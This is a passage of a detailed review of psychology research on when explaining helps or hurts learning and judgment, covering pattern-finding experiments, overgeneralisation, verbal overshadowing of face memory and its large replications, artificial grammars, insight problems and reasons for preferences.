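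The program also differs from students in that it never makes a careless slip or forgets a derivation, and it explains either every line or none. VanLehn and colleagues say much of their evidence about the students' methods comes from memory, because they had about 3,000 pages of transcripts and had counted only a few things in them.

In *The Content of Self-Explanations*, Chi and VanLehn sorted physics students' explanations of worked examples by where they could have come from. Some explanations applied a principle from the chapter to a line of the example. Others generalised from the line itself, and so produced knowledge that the chapter didn't contain. Of the 173 distinct ideas in the explanations, at most 31.5% could have followed from the text.

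A student who applies a known principle draws a conclusion that already followed from what they knew, as in the car park case. Generalising from a line is a guess that goes beyond what the student knew, and it counts as knowledge only if it has been tested.

### Repairing a wrong picture

Cascade can lack a physics rule, but it starts with no false ones. Students often start with false beliefs as well as gaps. By 2000, Chi was describing self-explanation as two processes: inferring what the text leaves out and repairing one's mental model, a person's working picture of how the parts of something fit together.

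The passage on the circulatory system from the 1994 study describes two loops, one through the lungs and one through the rest of the body. A pupil who believes that the heart sends blood round the body and back in a single loop may, if she only reads the passage, remember the sentence about the lungs and still keep her belief. If she has to explain why blood returns from the lungs to the heart before it goes to the rest of the body, she can't do so with a single loop, and she may notice that her picture is wrong.

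On this view, explaining can produce new knowledge even when the text leaves nothing out. Two pupils should explain different sentences, because each has a different mental picture to correct. The simplest gap-filling account instead predicts that they will explain the same sentences, the ones where the author left something out.

The physics students give some support to the view that the learner's own difficulty is what matters. Four students besides the one described above had trouble with negative directions, even though the textbook had covered the rule for the minus sign in an earlier chapter. But these students may only have forgotten the rule or failed to take it in, which is different from believing something false.

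In the 1994 study, the pupils who explained most learned the most, even though they made many wrong inferences. This fits model repair better than gap filling. If explaining only filled gaps, the wrong inferences should have done harm, whereas repair allows the learner to correct mistakes later. However, these pupils also made many more correct inferences, so the result is suggestive at best.

### Looking for a pattern

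Suppose someone asks why Bob has a cold, and the answer is that he caught a germ from a colleague. This explains the cold as one case of something that happens often. Some philosophers think all explanation works this way, and that an explanation is better if it covers more cases.

If so, people who try to explain something should look for a pattern that covers as much as possible. Williams and Lombrozo (2010), in *The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization*, tested this with drawings of eight robots, four called "glorps" and four called "drents". The obvious difference was body shape. Three of the four glorps were square and three of the four drents were round, so a rule based on body shape worked for 75% of the robots. A subtler difference was in the feet. Each robot had feet of a different shape, but all the glorps had pointed feet and all the drents had flat ones, so a rule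 based on feet worked for 100%.

In the first experiment, 150 people saw each robot with its name for 50 seconds. Half typed an explanation of why the robot might be a glorp or a drent, and half typed a description of it. Afterwards they all sorted new robots, including some with feet they had never seen, and said how they thought glorps and drents differed.

| What people gave as the difference | Explained (75 people) | Described (75 people) |
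|---|---|---|
| Feet (works for all the robots) | 26 | 6 |
| Bodies (works for three in four) | 14 | 40 |
| Something else, or nothing | 35 | 29 |

People who explained were about four times as likely to find the better rule as people who described, although most explainers still missed it. The describers mentioned feet more often, so the explainers' success was not due to paying more attention to feet. The explainers more often used words that could apply to several robots, such as "pointy", while the describers wrote things like "triangle" or "L-shaped". The explainers also used more general words for colours, even though the colours had no pattern to find.

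The describers were better at recognising most of the original robots later. This difference was clear even among people who had found neither rule, so it probably arose because describing was a better way to take in details, rather than because the explainers found the rule and then ignored everything else.

Williams and Lombrozo ran two further experiments with different comparison groups, in case describing the robots might have distracted people from a rule they would otherwise have found. In one, 240 people studied all the robots and then either explained two of them or thought aloud about two. Of the 120 who explained, 48 found the rule about feet, compared with 16 of the 120 who thought aloud. In the other, 120 people had two minutes with all eight robots. Of the 60 who explained, 17 found the rule about feet, compared with 8 of the 60 who studied however they liked.

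The comparison with thinking aloud is also relevant to Ericsson and Simon's distinction. Both groups talked while they looked at the robots, so talking can't account for the difference between them.

A more awkward possibility is that the word "explain" hinted that there was something to find. In the second and third experiments, everyone knew in advance that they would have to sort new robots, which gave both groups a reason to look for a difference. In the third, Williams and Lombrozo also asked people how likely it was that a single feature separated all the glorps from all the drents. The explainers' answers averaged 38% and the others' averaged 42%, so the instruction to explain doesn't seem to have made people more likely to expect a perfect rule.

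Many people explain without being asked. In the third experiment, 23 of the 60 who could study as they liked said they had tried to explain the robots' names. Across both groups, 19 of the 52 people who said they had tried to explain found the rule about feet, compared with 6 of the other 68. These people chose whether to explain, so the figures can't establish cause and effect. But they suggest that experiments of this kind understate the difference between explaining and not explaining.

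### Telling the accounts apart

The three accounts agree on a good deal. For instance, none of them predicts much benefit for arbitrary facts, which fits the large 2026 experiment on factual knowledge. They differ about when explaining should help:

| Account | What explaining does | When it should help most | When it should do little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap filling | Supplies a missing rule | A solution skips steps, and the learner knows enough to guess them | The learner can already derive every step |
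| Model repair | Corrects a false picture | The material conflicts with what the learner believes | The learner has no beliefs about the topic yet |
| Pattern search | Finds a rule that covers more cases | Several cases have something in common, even on an unfamiliar topic | The learner has to remember the details of each case |

The robot experiments favour the pattern-search account. Participants had no faulty theory of glorps, an invented category of robot, to correct, and no solution with missing steps to fill in. The other two accounts would have to be broadened to explain the result.

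The model repair account could be extended slightly, since people may decide while they study that glorps are square and then have to explain the round one. In the second experiment, some people explained the two robots that broke the rule about bodies, and others explained two that obeyed it. Of the 60 people who explained the exceptions, 26 gave the rule about feet, compared with 22 of the 60 who explained the ordinary robots. Explaining the exceptions had a clearer advantage on some measures, but the evidence for it was mixed. Noticing the exceptions was not enough to find the better rule. About two thirds of the people who thought aloud could recall that there were exceptions, but few of them found that rule.

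The physics students' self-explanations look closer to gap filling. Only 13 of the 204 that Chi and VanLehn analysed connected a goal with a group of steps. The students mostly took one line at a time and asked where it came from.

VanLehn and colleagues had also tried to make Cascade learn by comparing cases, but this failed because the learner usually had only one or two cases of each new rule. Comparison is the obvious approach when eight robots are shown side by side. Explaining may therefore produce knowledge in different ways depending on the material. A student with one worked example and a lot of background knowledge can ask what would make a step follow, while a student with many cases and no background knowledge can ask what the cases have in common.

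To find a rule, people have to think of it and then judge whether it fits the evidence. *Explanation Supports Hypothesis Generation in Learning*, a 2020 conference paper, separated these stages in an experiment and found that explaining made people more likely to think of the correct rule. Cascade's loose rules play a similar role, since they provide candidates that the program would not otherwise consider.

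What people already know affects which patterns they find. In a 2013 follow-up, *Explanation and prior knowledge interact to guide learning*, Williams and Lombrozo gave some people category names that let them connect the pattern with things they knew, and gave others names that didn't. Explaining and informative names together helped more than the sum of their separate effects. So outside the laboratory, people probably draw on background knowledge as they search for patterns.

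Williams and Lombrozo think that explaining probably helps in several ways, of which pattern search is only one. Their invented robots were a good way to test pattern search because nobody had prior beliefs about them. For the same reason, the experiments can't show how much of the benefit in a biology or physics lesson comes from correcting beliefs pupils already hold.

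## When does explaining lead people to a wrong rule or a wrong judgment?

People who explain things tend to look for a rule that covers every case. This helped in the robot experiments because there was such a rule, but often there isn't one. Most English verbs form the past tense with "-ed", but a child who relies on this will say "goed". Explaining might make learners hold on to a neat rule and take longer to learn the cases that break it.

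### A rule that works for eight vehicles out of ten

Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder (2013), in *The Hazards of Explanation*, had 240 people learn to sort ten invented vehicles into two kinds, "Dax" and "Kez". Each person read a list of a vehicle's features, had up to ten seconds to guess its kind, saw the right answer, and then studied the vehicle for seven seconds. During those seven seconds, some people explained aloud why it might be a Dax or a Kez, and the others said whatever they were thinking. Everyone repeated the ten vehicles until they got them all right in one pass or had finished 15 passes.

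There were two ways to tell the kinds apart. Every vehicle had its own colour, which never changed, so people could memorise that the red one was a Dax. Each also had a feature that suggested a cold or a warm climate. For half the participants, this clue always matched the label. For the other half, the researchers swapped the clues of one Dax and one Kez, and chose a new pair to swap on every pass. One pass might have looked like this:

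| Colour | Climate clue | Correct label | Label if "cold" means Dax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | Drives on glaciers | Dax | Dax |
| Silver | Made in Africa | Dax | **Kez** |
| Purple | Used in mountain climbing | Dax | Dax |
| Red | Heavily insulated | Dax | Dax |
| Yellow | Has treads | Dax | Dax |
| Cyan | Drives in jungles | Kez | Kez |
| Magenta | Made in Norway | Kez | **Dax** |
| Olive | Has wheels | Kez | Kez |
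| Maroon | Lightly insulated | Kez | Kez |
| Lime | Used on safaris | Kez | Kez |

A learner who keeps to the climate rule gets the silver and magenta vehicles wrong and scores 80% on every pass, while one who memorises all ten colours scores 100%.

The rule is tempting because memorising does worse at first. Someone who knows the labels of *k* colours and guesses the rest will get 5 + *k*/2 vehicles out of ten right on average, so they need to know six colours to match the rule. It is better to memorise colours and use the rule only for those one hasn't learned yet. This gives 8 + *k*/5 on average, or about nine out of ten for someone who knows six colours. The rule does no harm to learners who keep memorising colours and trust their memory when it conflicts with the rule.

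The explainers seem to have done less of this. With the unreliable clue, they took longer to learn the vehicles than the people who thought aloud (by 0.38 standard deviations), and 52% of them never had a perfect pass, compared with 25% of those who thought aloud. With the reliable clue, the explainers learned slightly faster, but that difference could be due to chance.

In tests afterwards, explainers were better than non-explainers at labelling a vehicle from its climate clue alone, but worse at labelling one from its colour alone. When a new vehicle had the colour of a Dax and the climate clue of a Kez, or the reverse, explainers were more likely to classify it by the climate clue. They also mentioned climate more often and colour less often when asked how the two kinds differed.

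As with the robots, both groups talked, so talking can't explain the difference. A computer error destroyed nearly all the voice recordings, so the researchers could not check what the explainers had said. Explaining also didn't harm everyone, since almost half of the explainers learned all ten vehicles.

### Who gives to charity?

People may expect a rule for sorting vehicles but not for human behaviour, which they often attribute to individual character. In a second experiment, Williams and colleagues had 164 people learn which of ten individuals often gave to charity and which rarely did. Each individual was shown with a picture, a name, an age and a personality trait. In one version, younger people and more outgoing people rarely gave. For some participants these two patterns always held, and for others each pattern had two exceptions.

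One group explained each individual's behaviour during study. The control group studied for the same time, knowing they would have to explain the behaviour later. Both groups therefore had reason to expect that the behaviour could be explained, so it is unlikely that the word "explain" simply hinted at a pattern.

Participants who explained made 0.54 standard deviations more errors when the patterns had exceptions, but explaining made no detectable difference when the patterns always held. Those who explained were already worse at the exceptions on the second pass and were still worse on the fifth, after seeing the right answer for every individual four times.

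The explainers also made slightly more errors on individuals who fitted the patterns, though this could be chance. If they had stuck to a rule, they should have done well on these people. The researchers suspect that some explainers switched between age and personality when one of them failed, and so kept looking for a pattern. The test of whether the extra errors were concentrated on the exceptions fell just short of statistical significance.

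### Better at one thing and worse at another

In other studies, explaining helped people gain one kind of knowledge but hindered them in gaining another. Berthold and colleagues (2011) had college students work through an online course on tax law. Some took notes, and others answered prompts about the reasons behind the rules. The prompted students wrote more about the principles and understood them better, but they did fewer calculations during the course and were worse at solving problems afterwards.

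Psychologists call the first kind of knowledge conceptual and the second procedural. The trade-off can also reverse, so that conceptual knowledge suffers. In a 2006 study by Große and Renkl, learners who answered prompts to compare two solution methods understood the material less well than learners who studied the examples without explaining. Learners seem to get better at what the prompt makes them think about, and they may neglect the rest.

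Explaining can also impair memory for details. Williams and colleagues cite a 1991 study by Needham and Begg in which people either explained the solutions to riddle-like problems or tried to memorise them. The explainers were better at solving similar new problems but worse at remembering the ones they had studied. Similarly, in a 2014 study by Legare and Lombrozo, preschool children who explained how a device worked were better at applying the idea to a new task but worse at remembering details such as the colours of its parts.

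Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on what the learner needs. Forgetting the colour of a part rarely matters, but an accountant has to calculate the tax correctly as well as understand the law. In some subjects, the details are most of what there is to learn. In two studies, adults learning English as a second language who explained correct examples of grammar rules took much longer than those who only studied the examples. They became better at stating the rules, but were no better than the other learners at using them.

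### Explaining a contradiction away

Explaining can also distort people's judgment of what they have just read. *Reasoning about possibilities*, a paper on logic and how people reason, gives an example along these lines:

- Any pilot who falls out of a plane will die.
- One pilot fell out of a plane and survived.

One statement says that a pilot who falls from a plane dies, and another says that a pilot fell and didn't die. The statements can't both be true, yet people quickly think of ways to reconcile them. Perhaps the plane was on the ground, or the pilot landed in a deep snowdrift. One suggestion was that the pilot was already dead.

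*Hidden Conflicts* (Khemlani and Johnson-Laird, 2012) reports five studies in which people who had explained a pair of inconsistent statements found it harder to see the inconsistency. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024), which later adapted the task for language models, describes the materials as 12 sets of statements. The first statement in each set had the form "If A then it is always the case that B". In the inconsistent version, the second was "A, but it is not the case that B". In the consistent version, it was only "It is not the case that B", which can be true together with the first if A is false. The participants had no training in logic. Some explained how the inconsistent statements could both hold and then judged whether they could. Others judged first and explained afterwards, and they did significantly better.

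Asking people how two statements can both be true implies that they can be, so people might have just given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Khemlani and Johnson-Laird designed their second experiment to rule this out. In two further experiments, other groups judged or justified which of the events was more surprising. These groups had no extra trouble seeing the inconsistency, so thinking hard about the statements isn't enough to produce the effect. The effect appeared again in the last experiment, where the same people did every version of the task.

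The researchers propose that an explanation changes how people read the first statement. Once people have thought of the snow drift, they read "any pilot who falls will die" as a claim about what normally happens. That reading allows exceptions, so the two statements no longer contradict each other.

This is a sensible way to listen in ordinary conversation, where someone who says that birds fly does not mean penguins. *Explanatory reasoning*, a summary of this line of research, points out that the habit helps people make sense of generalizations, but that a false explanation works just as well. Nobody in the experiments had evidence of a snow drift. The statements also used the word "always", which rules out exceptions, so the people who explained made a mistake. A detective who thinks of a reason why two witnesses could both be right may likewise stop noticing that one of them must be wrong.

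### What the learner already believes

People need some knowledge to find a pattern, even a misleading one. None of the ten vehicles shared a climate clue with another. Only someone who knows what vehicles need in the cold would see that "drives on glaciers" and "has treads" belong together. Someone who knew nothing about climates would have seen ten unrelated facts and might have had to learn the colours.

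In the follow-up study that gave some people informative category names, Williams and Lombrozo (2013) concluded that explaining makes people use their prior knowledge to judge how widely a pattern applies. This is useful when the knowledge is correct, but if it is wrong, explaining could make a false pattern look more general than it is.

Kuhn and Katz (2009) showed that explaining one's own beliefs can do harm. Middle-school pupils predicted the results of experiments in which several factors might matter. Some also explained why they thought each factor would have an effect, while others only made predictions. The predictions were often wrong. Later, the pupils who had explained were less successful at basing their claims on evidence. They tended to describe how a factor could produce the result and to ignore data on whether the factor and the result went together. For example, someone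 who believes that sugar makes children hyperactive can explain how a burst of energy would do it without checking whether children behave differently after eating sugar.

Explaining one's own ideas is much less risky when they are right. In a 1962 experiment by Gagné and Smith, high-school boys who gave a reason for each move while solving easy problems did better on harder problems later. They usually solved the easy problems correctly, so most of their reasons supported good moves. Explaining one's own answers can also help when learners find out whether the answers are right before explaining them. In Kuhn and Katz's study, by contrast, pupils explained predictions that nobody had yet confirmed or corrected.

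### Do the harms and the benefits have the same cause?

Williams and colleagues argue that explaining both helps and hurts because it makes people look for broad patterns. Their best evidence is that the explainers knew more about climate and less about colour whether the climate clue was reliable or not. The instructions were identical, and the vehicles differed only in whether two of the clues had been swapped, so the same process probably produced both results.

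The results also count against the idea that explaining simply makes people work harder or pay more attention. If it did, the explainers should have learned the colours better too. The prompt also asked about one vehicle at a time, which could just as easily have drawn attention to what was unique about that vehicle.

Williams and colleagues suggest that the prompts in the tax law study led students to generalise about concepts instead of procedures. That may be true, but lost practice is a simpler explanation and could account for the result without any search for patterns. Students who spend time writing about principles have less time for calculations, and people who practise calculating less tend to calculate worse.

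Pattern search fits the inconsistency experiments least well, because there was no set of cases to compare and explaining had the opposite effect on the rule. People who explained the vehicles relied too much on a rule that had exceptions, whereas people who explained the pilot's survival accepted the exception and weakened a rule that was supposed to have none. In both situations a counterexample had less effect than it should have, but seemingly for different reasons. With the pilot, people used what they knew about causes to invent a story that removed the conflict.

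The overgeneralization probably comes from the same search for patterns that produces the benefits. The other harms may only show that explaining takes time and that people are good at thinking of causes. This difference helps predict when explaining will go wrong. A teacher could reduce the harm in the tax course by adding calculation practice, but more practice would only slowly help a learner who keeps looking for a rule that doesn't exist.

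### When wrong explanations do no lasting harm

People can explain something wrongly and still learn it. In the 1994 study of the circulatory system, the pupils who explained the most also learned the most, even though they made many wrong inferences, so those mistakes probably did little lasting harm.

The people sorting vehicles did not recover as well as the pupils, even though they got far more feedback, seeing the right answer after every guess. One likely reason is that they had no better explanation to replace the wrong one. A pupil who gives up the idea that blood travels in a single loop can replace it with two loops, which explain more of the passage. Someone who gives up the climate rule is left with ten separate colours to memorise, and being red is no reason for a vehicle to be a Dax. Explaining can lead the pupil to the better idea, but it helps little with memorising a list.

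Explaining a false idea can also help when learners know it is false. Siegler and Chen (2008) had children predict how the water level would change in a displacement task. Some then explained only the correct result, while others also explained why a common prediction was wrong. The second group did better on new problems. Kuhn and Katz's pupils, by contrast, were defending ideas they believed.

Ignoring exceptions can even be right. Williams and colleagues point out that when observations vary a lot, a few odd cases may lead a learner to give up a real pattern. A pupil who times a pendulum with a stopwatch will get some readings that don't fit, mostly because of slow reactions. Looking for a broad pattern works better in this case than memorising every reading.

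## When does putting a thing into words make people worse at it?

Explaining can lead people to overgeneralize, but putting something into words can also make people worse at it when there is no rule to look for. A witness who describes a robber may become worse at picking him out of a line-up. Psychologists have reported similar harm when people try to state a pattern they picked up without noticing, talk while solving a puzzle, or list their reasons for liking a jam. Some of these findings have held up in large replications and others have not.

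### Describing a face

Schooler and Engstler-Schooler (1990), in *Verbal overshadowing of visual memories*, showed people a video of a staged bank robbery. Twenty minutes later, some of them wrote a description of the robber and the others listed US states and their capitals. Everyone then looked at photographs of eight men and either picked one as the robber or said he wasn't there. Of the people who had listed capitals, 64% chose correctly, compared with 39% of those who had described him.

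This was surprising because recalling something usually makes it easier to remember later. It was also worrying, since police routinely ask witnesses for descriptions. But the original experiments were small, and later studies tended to find a weaker effect or none.

Alogna, Attaya and colleagues (2014), in *Registered Replication Report*, describe a much larger test in which 31 laboratories repeated the experiment with the original video and photographs, each following a preregistered plan. The shared instructions mistakenly had people describe the robber straight after the video and then do a crossword for 20 minutes, when the crossword should have come first. One laboratory noticed, and before anyone had analysed the results, the organisers arranged a second round in the intended order, which 22 of the laboratories completed.

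| When people described the robber | Describers who chose correctly | Others who chose correctly | Difference (95% confidence interval) | Difference in the 1990 experiment with this order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight after the video, 20 minutes before the line-up | 51% | 55% | 4 points (0.9 to 7.2) | 22 points |
| 20 minutes after the video, just before the line-up | 38% | 54% | 16 points (12.1 to 20.5) | 25 points |

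In the first round, describers did slightly better in ten of the 31 laboratories, and no laboratory could distinguish its own result from zero. Describers' small disadvantage appeared only when the organisers combined the data. In the second round, describers did worse in all 22 laboratories, and the results varied no more than chance would predict.

The evidence that a delayed description harms recognition is therefore strong, at least for this robber. Every laboratory used the same video and line-up, and the analysis included only White participants aged 18 to 25. The effect might be quite different from 16 points with other faces and other witnesses.

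Swapping the tasks also changed both how old the memory was when people described it and how long they then waited for the line-up. Which change matters has practical consequences for police. They rarely hold a line-up immediately after taking a description, so if the harm fades during the wait, it will seldom affect a real case. But witnesses also rarely describe a suspect within minutes of a crime, so if older memories are more vulnerable, most witnesses are at risk.

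In *Nonlinear effect amplification*, Protzko, Lundmark and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of delay. They had 4,501 American adults describe the robber or list capitals 5, 10, 15 or 20 minutes after the video. Describing him made no detectable difference at 5 or 10 minutes, but it lowered the share of correct choices by about 7 percentage points at 15 minutes and 6 at 20. In a second study, with 3,174 people, the reduction grew from 3 points at 11 minutes to 8 points at 14.

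Protzko and colleagues think the harm sets in suddenly, between 12 and 14 minutes. That is more precise than their data allow, because the harm measured at each delay has a margin of error of about 6 points. They also suggest that the wait before the line-up makes little difference, because the harm was about the same whether the line-up followed at once (in the 14-minute group) or five minutes later (in the 15-minute group). But those groups come from different studies, and one had five minutes to write while the other had one, so we still don't know how much each delay matters.

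### The description, the way of looking, or caution?

Schooler and Engstler-Schooler first suggested that people confuse the face with their own description of it. A description such as "brown hair, thin lips" fits many men, so someone who compares the photographs with it may choose the wrong one.

*Why do words hurt?* (Chin and Schooler, 2008) reviews several findings that fit this idea. Describing did the most harm when people had to fill 25 lines, guessing if necessary. In a study of wine, describing a taste hurt regular drinkers without training, who could presumably taste more than they could put into words. It did not hurt trained experts, who had the vocabulary, or people who didn't drink wine, who had little to describe. In another study, describing a mushroom made people worse at recognising it if they had been trained by sight, but better if they had been trained by learning concepts.

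The visual memory probably survives the description. Brandimonte, Schooler and Gabbino argue that both remain and compete. They point to one of the 1990 experiments, in which describing did less harm when people had little time to choose. The idea is that the picture comes to mind before the words. If describing had erased the picture, limiting people's time could not have helped.

Other results are hard to explain by the content of people's descriptions. People who describe a face accurately are often no better at recognising it than people who describe it badly. Describing one face can also impair memory for a different face, and in one experiment describing a car impaired memory for a face, even though a description of a car contains no details that could be mistaken for facial features.

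Describing might instead change how people look at the photographs. People normally recognise a face as a whole, but they have to describe it one feature at a time, and they may still be thinking about separate features when they see the line-up. Macrae and Lewis tested this without asking anyone to describe the robber. They showed people large letters made up of small ones, such as an S made of Js. Those who read out the small letters were then worse at finding the robber than a control group, and those who read out the large letters were better.

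This account also explains why the harm disappeared when people listened to music or worked on a maze after describing a face. But as Chin and Schooler acknowledge, hardly anyone had measured the supposed change in how people look at things. Researchers mostly inferred it from the harm it was meant to explain.

A third possibility is that describers remember the face just as well but become more cautious. After struggling for five minutes to describe the robber, they may decide their memory is poor and pick nobody. *Verbalizing facial memory* (Clare and Lewandowsky, 2004) found that describers were more reluctant to choose anyone, whether or not the robber was in the line-up. When people had to choose someone, describing made no difference. The 2014 replication could not test this properly because its line-ups always included the robber. When describers made a mistake, though, they more often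 said he wasn't there.

### Separating caution from memory

A cautious witness picks out fewer guilty people and also fewer innocent ones. A witness with a poor memory has trouble telling them apart. Psychologists separate the two with a measure called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(share who pick the guilty man) − z(share who pick an innocent man)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Someone who is guessing picks the guilty and the innocent equally often, so their d′ is 0. Becoming more cautious lowers both terms, so d′ can stay the same.

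Wilson, Seale-Carlisle and Mickes (2018), in *The Effects of Verbal Descriptions on Performance in Lineups and Showups*, used the same robbery video but tested some people with photographs that did not include the robber. In two of their experiments, people saw a single photograph and said whether it showed the robber. The d′ values below are calculated from the rounded percentages.

| When people wrote | What they wrote | Picked the robber | Picked an innocent man | d′ |
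|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight after the video | Description | 57% | 18% | 1.09 |
| Straight after the video | Capitals | 65% | 29% | 0.94 |
| 20 minutes later | Description | 43% | 17% | 0.78 |
| 20 minutes later | Capitals | 68% | 25% | 1.14 |

Describers were more cautious whether they wrote straight away or after 20 minutes. Those who wrote straight away could tell the robber from an innocent man about as well as non-describers could, and their slight advantage could be due to chance. Those who wrote after 20 minutes were significantly worse at it than non-describers. Two experiments with six-person line-ups gave the same pattern, and the four experiments together included almost 3,900 people.

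So caution accounts for part of the original effect, and perhaps for all of it when people describe the face immediately. When they describe it after a delay, they also become worse at telling faces apart. Some earlier studies support this, since they found harm even when people had to choose someone. Protzko and colleagues got less consistent results when they left out everyone who said the robber wasn't there. Most of the harm remained at 15 minutes, but at 20 minutes it disappeared in the group that had written for five minutes.

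Wilson and colleagues think that delayed descriptions do harm because they are vaguer. People who waited 20 minutes before describing the robber used fewer words that distinguished him from the other men. The researchers then gave the descriptions to students who had never seen the video and asked them to find the robber among eight photographs. He was found by 14% of students who read immediate descriptions and 3% of those who read delayed ones. Guessing would give about 12.5%. Each group had only about 65 students, so the difference is roughly nine people against two, but it supports the original idea that witnesses' own words mislead them.

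*No verbal overshadowing in aphantasia* (Monzel, Handlogten and Reuter, 2024) suggests that the harm also depends on having a mental picture. It found the usual effect in 70 people but not in 61 people with aphantasia, who cannot form mental images. That group is small for detecting an effect that large laboratories sometimes miss. Chin and Schooler expect verbal overshadowing to have different causes in different situations, which seems likely, since no single account explains both the vague descriptions and the car.

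For a court, the witness's confidence matters more than whether they gave a description. In the delayed line-up experiment, among highly confident people who picked either the robber or an innocent suspect, 91% of those who had described the robber were right, compared with 95% of those who hadn't.

### Patterns people can't state

To study implicit learning in the laboratory, Arthur Reber used artificial grammars, which are sets of rules for producing strings of letters. The rules work like a small map. You begin at the start, and at each point you add one of the permitted letters and move on:

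| Where you are | Letters you may add |
|---|---|
| Start | T (go to A) or P (go to B) |
| A | S (stay at A) or X (go to C) |
| B | T (stay at B) or V (go to D) |
| C | X (go to B) or S (finish) |
| D | P (go to C) or V (finish) |

The string TSXS follows the rules because T leads to A, S stays there, X leads to C, and S finishes. TPXS breaks them because only S or X may follow a first T. People who memorise correct strings totalling a few dozen letters, without knowing that there are rules, can later sort new strings into correct and incorrect ones more accurately than chance. When asked how, they usually can't give rules good enough to explain their scores.

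In 1976, Reber reported that people who knew that strings of letters followed rules, and tried to find those rules, took longer to memorise the strings than people who only memorised them. They were also worse at judging whether new strings followed the rules. This may have had little to do with putting the rules into words, since someone looking for rules has less attention left for the letters.

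Fallshore and Schooler (1993), in *Post-encoding Verbalization Impairs Transfer on Artificial Grammar Tasks*, dealt with this problem by having students write only after everyone had finished memorising. Ten students spent four minutes writing down the rules they had learned, while 11 others wrote down the rules of a sport. All of them then sorted 44 new letter strings, seeing each one twice without being told about the repetition. The students who had written about the letter strings got 47.7 of the 88 answers right on average, and the others got 56.1.

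Both groups had the same chance to memorise, so divided attention can't explain the difference. But guessing alone would give a score of 44, so the study compares students who had learned something with students who seemed to know almost nothing. With only 21 people, it could easily have exaggerated the difference. The writers may also have kept their implicit knowledge but trusted the bad rules they had just written down.

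Other studies have had mixed results. In 1984, Dulany, Carlson and Dewey did not find the disadvantage that Reber had found for people who looked for rules. They also had people mark the part of each string that made it right or wrong, and those marks were good enough to account for the scores. Perhaps people can point to more than they can put into a general rule, for example by noticing that many correct strings end in VV. Reber and colleagues found in 1980 that looking for rules helped when the strings were arranged to make the pattern easy to see. Trying to state a pattern may therefore do harm mainly when people are unlikely to get it right.

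### Talking through a puzzle

Suppose you have a candle, some matches and a box of drawing pins, and you have to fix the candle to a wall so that wax doesn't drip on the table below. Most people try to attach the candle directly with pins or melted wax. The solution is to empty the box, pin it to the wall and stand the candle in it. Psychologists call this an insight problem because people tend to get stuck and then see the answer suddenly, when they stop thinking of the box as a container for pins.

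Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks reported in 1993 that people who put their thoughts into words while they worked solved fewer insight problems than people who worked silently. Talking did not hurt their performance on analytic problems, which people can solve step by step. They concluded that insight depends on processes people can't report, and that talking interferes with those processes.

Others have had trouble finding the effect. In 2004, Fleck and Weisberg gave people the candle problem, and those who thought aloud did about as well as those who worked in silence. Gilhooly, Fioratou and Henretty (2010) had 40 people think aloud and 40 stay silent while solving verbal and spatial problems, some of each kind needing insight. Talking did more harm on spatial problems than on verbal ones, but its effect didn't reliably depend on whether a problem needed insight. This suggests talking may hurt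 when people have to translate pictures into words, which is closer to the result for faces than to a special rule about insight.

In *Turning the Lens of Science on Itself* (2014), Schooler also writes that the effects on insight and several other tasks were harder to get in later attempts than at first. The simplest explanation is that the first studies were small and happened to overestimate the effect. Schooler accepts that this could be why but suspects something else may also be involved.

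A meta-analysis by Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) covers 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, that compared people who spoke while doing a task with people who did the same task silently. Simply thinking aloud had an average effect on performance close to zero (a correlation of −0.03). People who were asked to describe or explain what they were doing performed better than the silent group. Both kinds of speaking tended to slow people down.

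This supports Ericsson and Simon's distinction between thinking aloud and explaining, which Ericsson (2002) had already used to account for verbal overshadowing. A witness who has to write about a face for five minutes must produce new material rather than report thoughts that were already in words. For faces, this new material is worse than the witness's original memory.

An average effect of zero can hide differences between people. In a 2002 study by Kim, thinking aloud impaired the reasoning of East Asian Americans but not of European Americans, though all were native English speakers. Chin and Schooler take this as a sign that talking pushes people towards a more analytic style, which would disrupt those who don't usually reason that way. This is only one study, but it is a reason not to assume that thinking aloud is harmless for everyone.

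### Giving reasons for a preference

People may find it hard to say why they like a jam. Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler (1991) had 49 students taste five strawberry jams that experts had ranked for a consumer magazine. Some students first listed their reasons for liking or disliking each jam, and then everyone rated the jams. The correlation between students' ratings and the experts' rankings averaged 0.55 for students who gave no reasons and 0.11 for those who did.

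One explanation is that people list the reasons that are easiest to put into words and then change their opinion to match. A student may write that a jam is lumpy, because lumps are easy to describe, and rate it lower even though the lumps didn't matter much to them when they tasted it.

Experts' rankings are a questionable measure of whether someone has chosen a jam well, because people's tastes differ. A 1993 study by Wilson and others used a better measure, people's satisfaction with their own choices. Students chose a poster to take home, and those who had first analysed the reasons for their preferences were less satisfied with it a few weeks later. Both results suggest that analysing reasons can lead to worse choices, though people may do better when the important features of a choice are easy to name, such as the rent of a flat.

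In 2004, Ap Dijksterhuis claimed that people choose better between complicated options if they stop thinking about them. Participants read 12 facts about each of four imaginary apartments. One apartment had mostly good features and another had mostly bad ones. Some people judged the apartments at once, some thought carefully for three minutes first, and others spent three minutes on a distracting task first. The distracted group was best at telling the good apartment from the bad one. Dijksterhuis argued that they had kept weighing the facts unconsciously.

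This finding has not held up. Nieuwenstein and colleagues (2015) tested 399 people under the conditions its supporters considered most favourable and found no advantage for distraction. Their meta-analysis showed that the earlier positive results came from small studies. The experiments did not closely test verbalizing, because people can deliberate without saying or writing their reasons. But the 2015 results do remove one argument for the idea that careful thought spoils complicated choices.

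### Tilting an imaginary glass

A narrow glass and a wide glass are the same height and filled with water to the same level. If you tilt both, which spills first? Most people who try to answer by thinking about it get this wrong, and many say that both spill at the same angle.

The wide glass spills first. As a glass tilts, the water surface stays level, so the water climbs one side of the glass and drops down the other. The further the side is from the middle, the higher the water climbs. If *w* is the width of the glass and *h* is the distance from the water to the rim, water reaches the rim at an angle θ given by:

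tan θ = 2*h* / *w*

If the water is 3 cm below the rim, a glass 6 cm wide spills when tilted 45° and one 10 cm wide spills at about 31°, as long as the water still covers the bottom.

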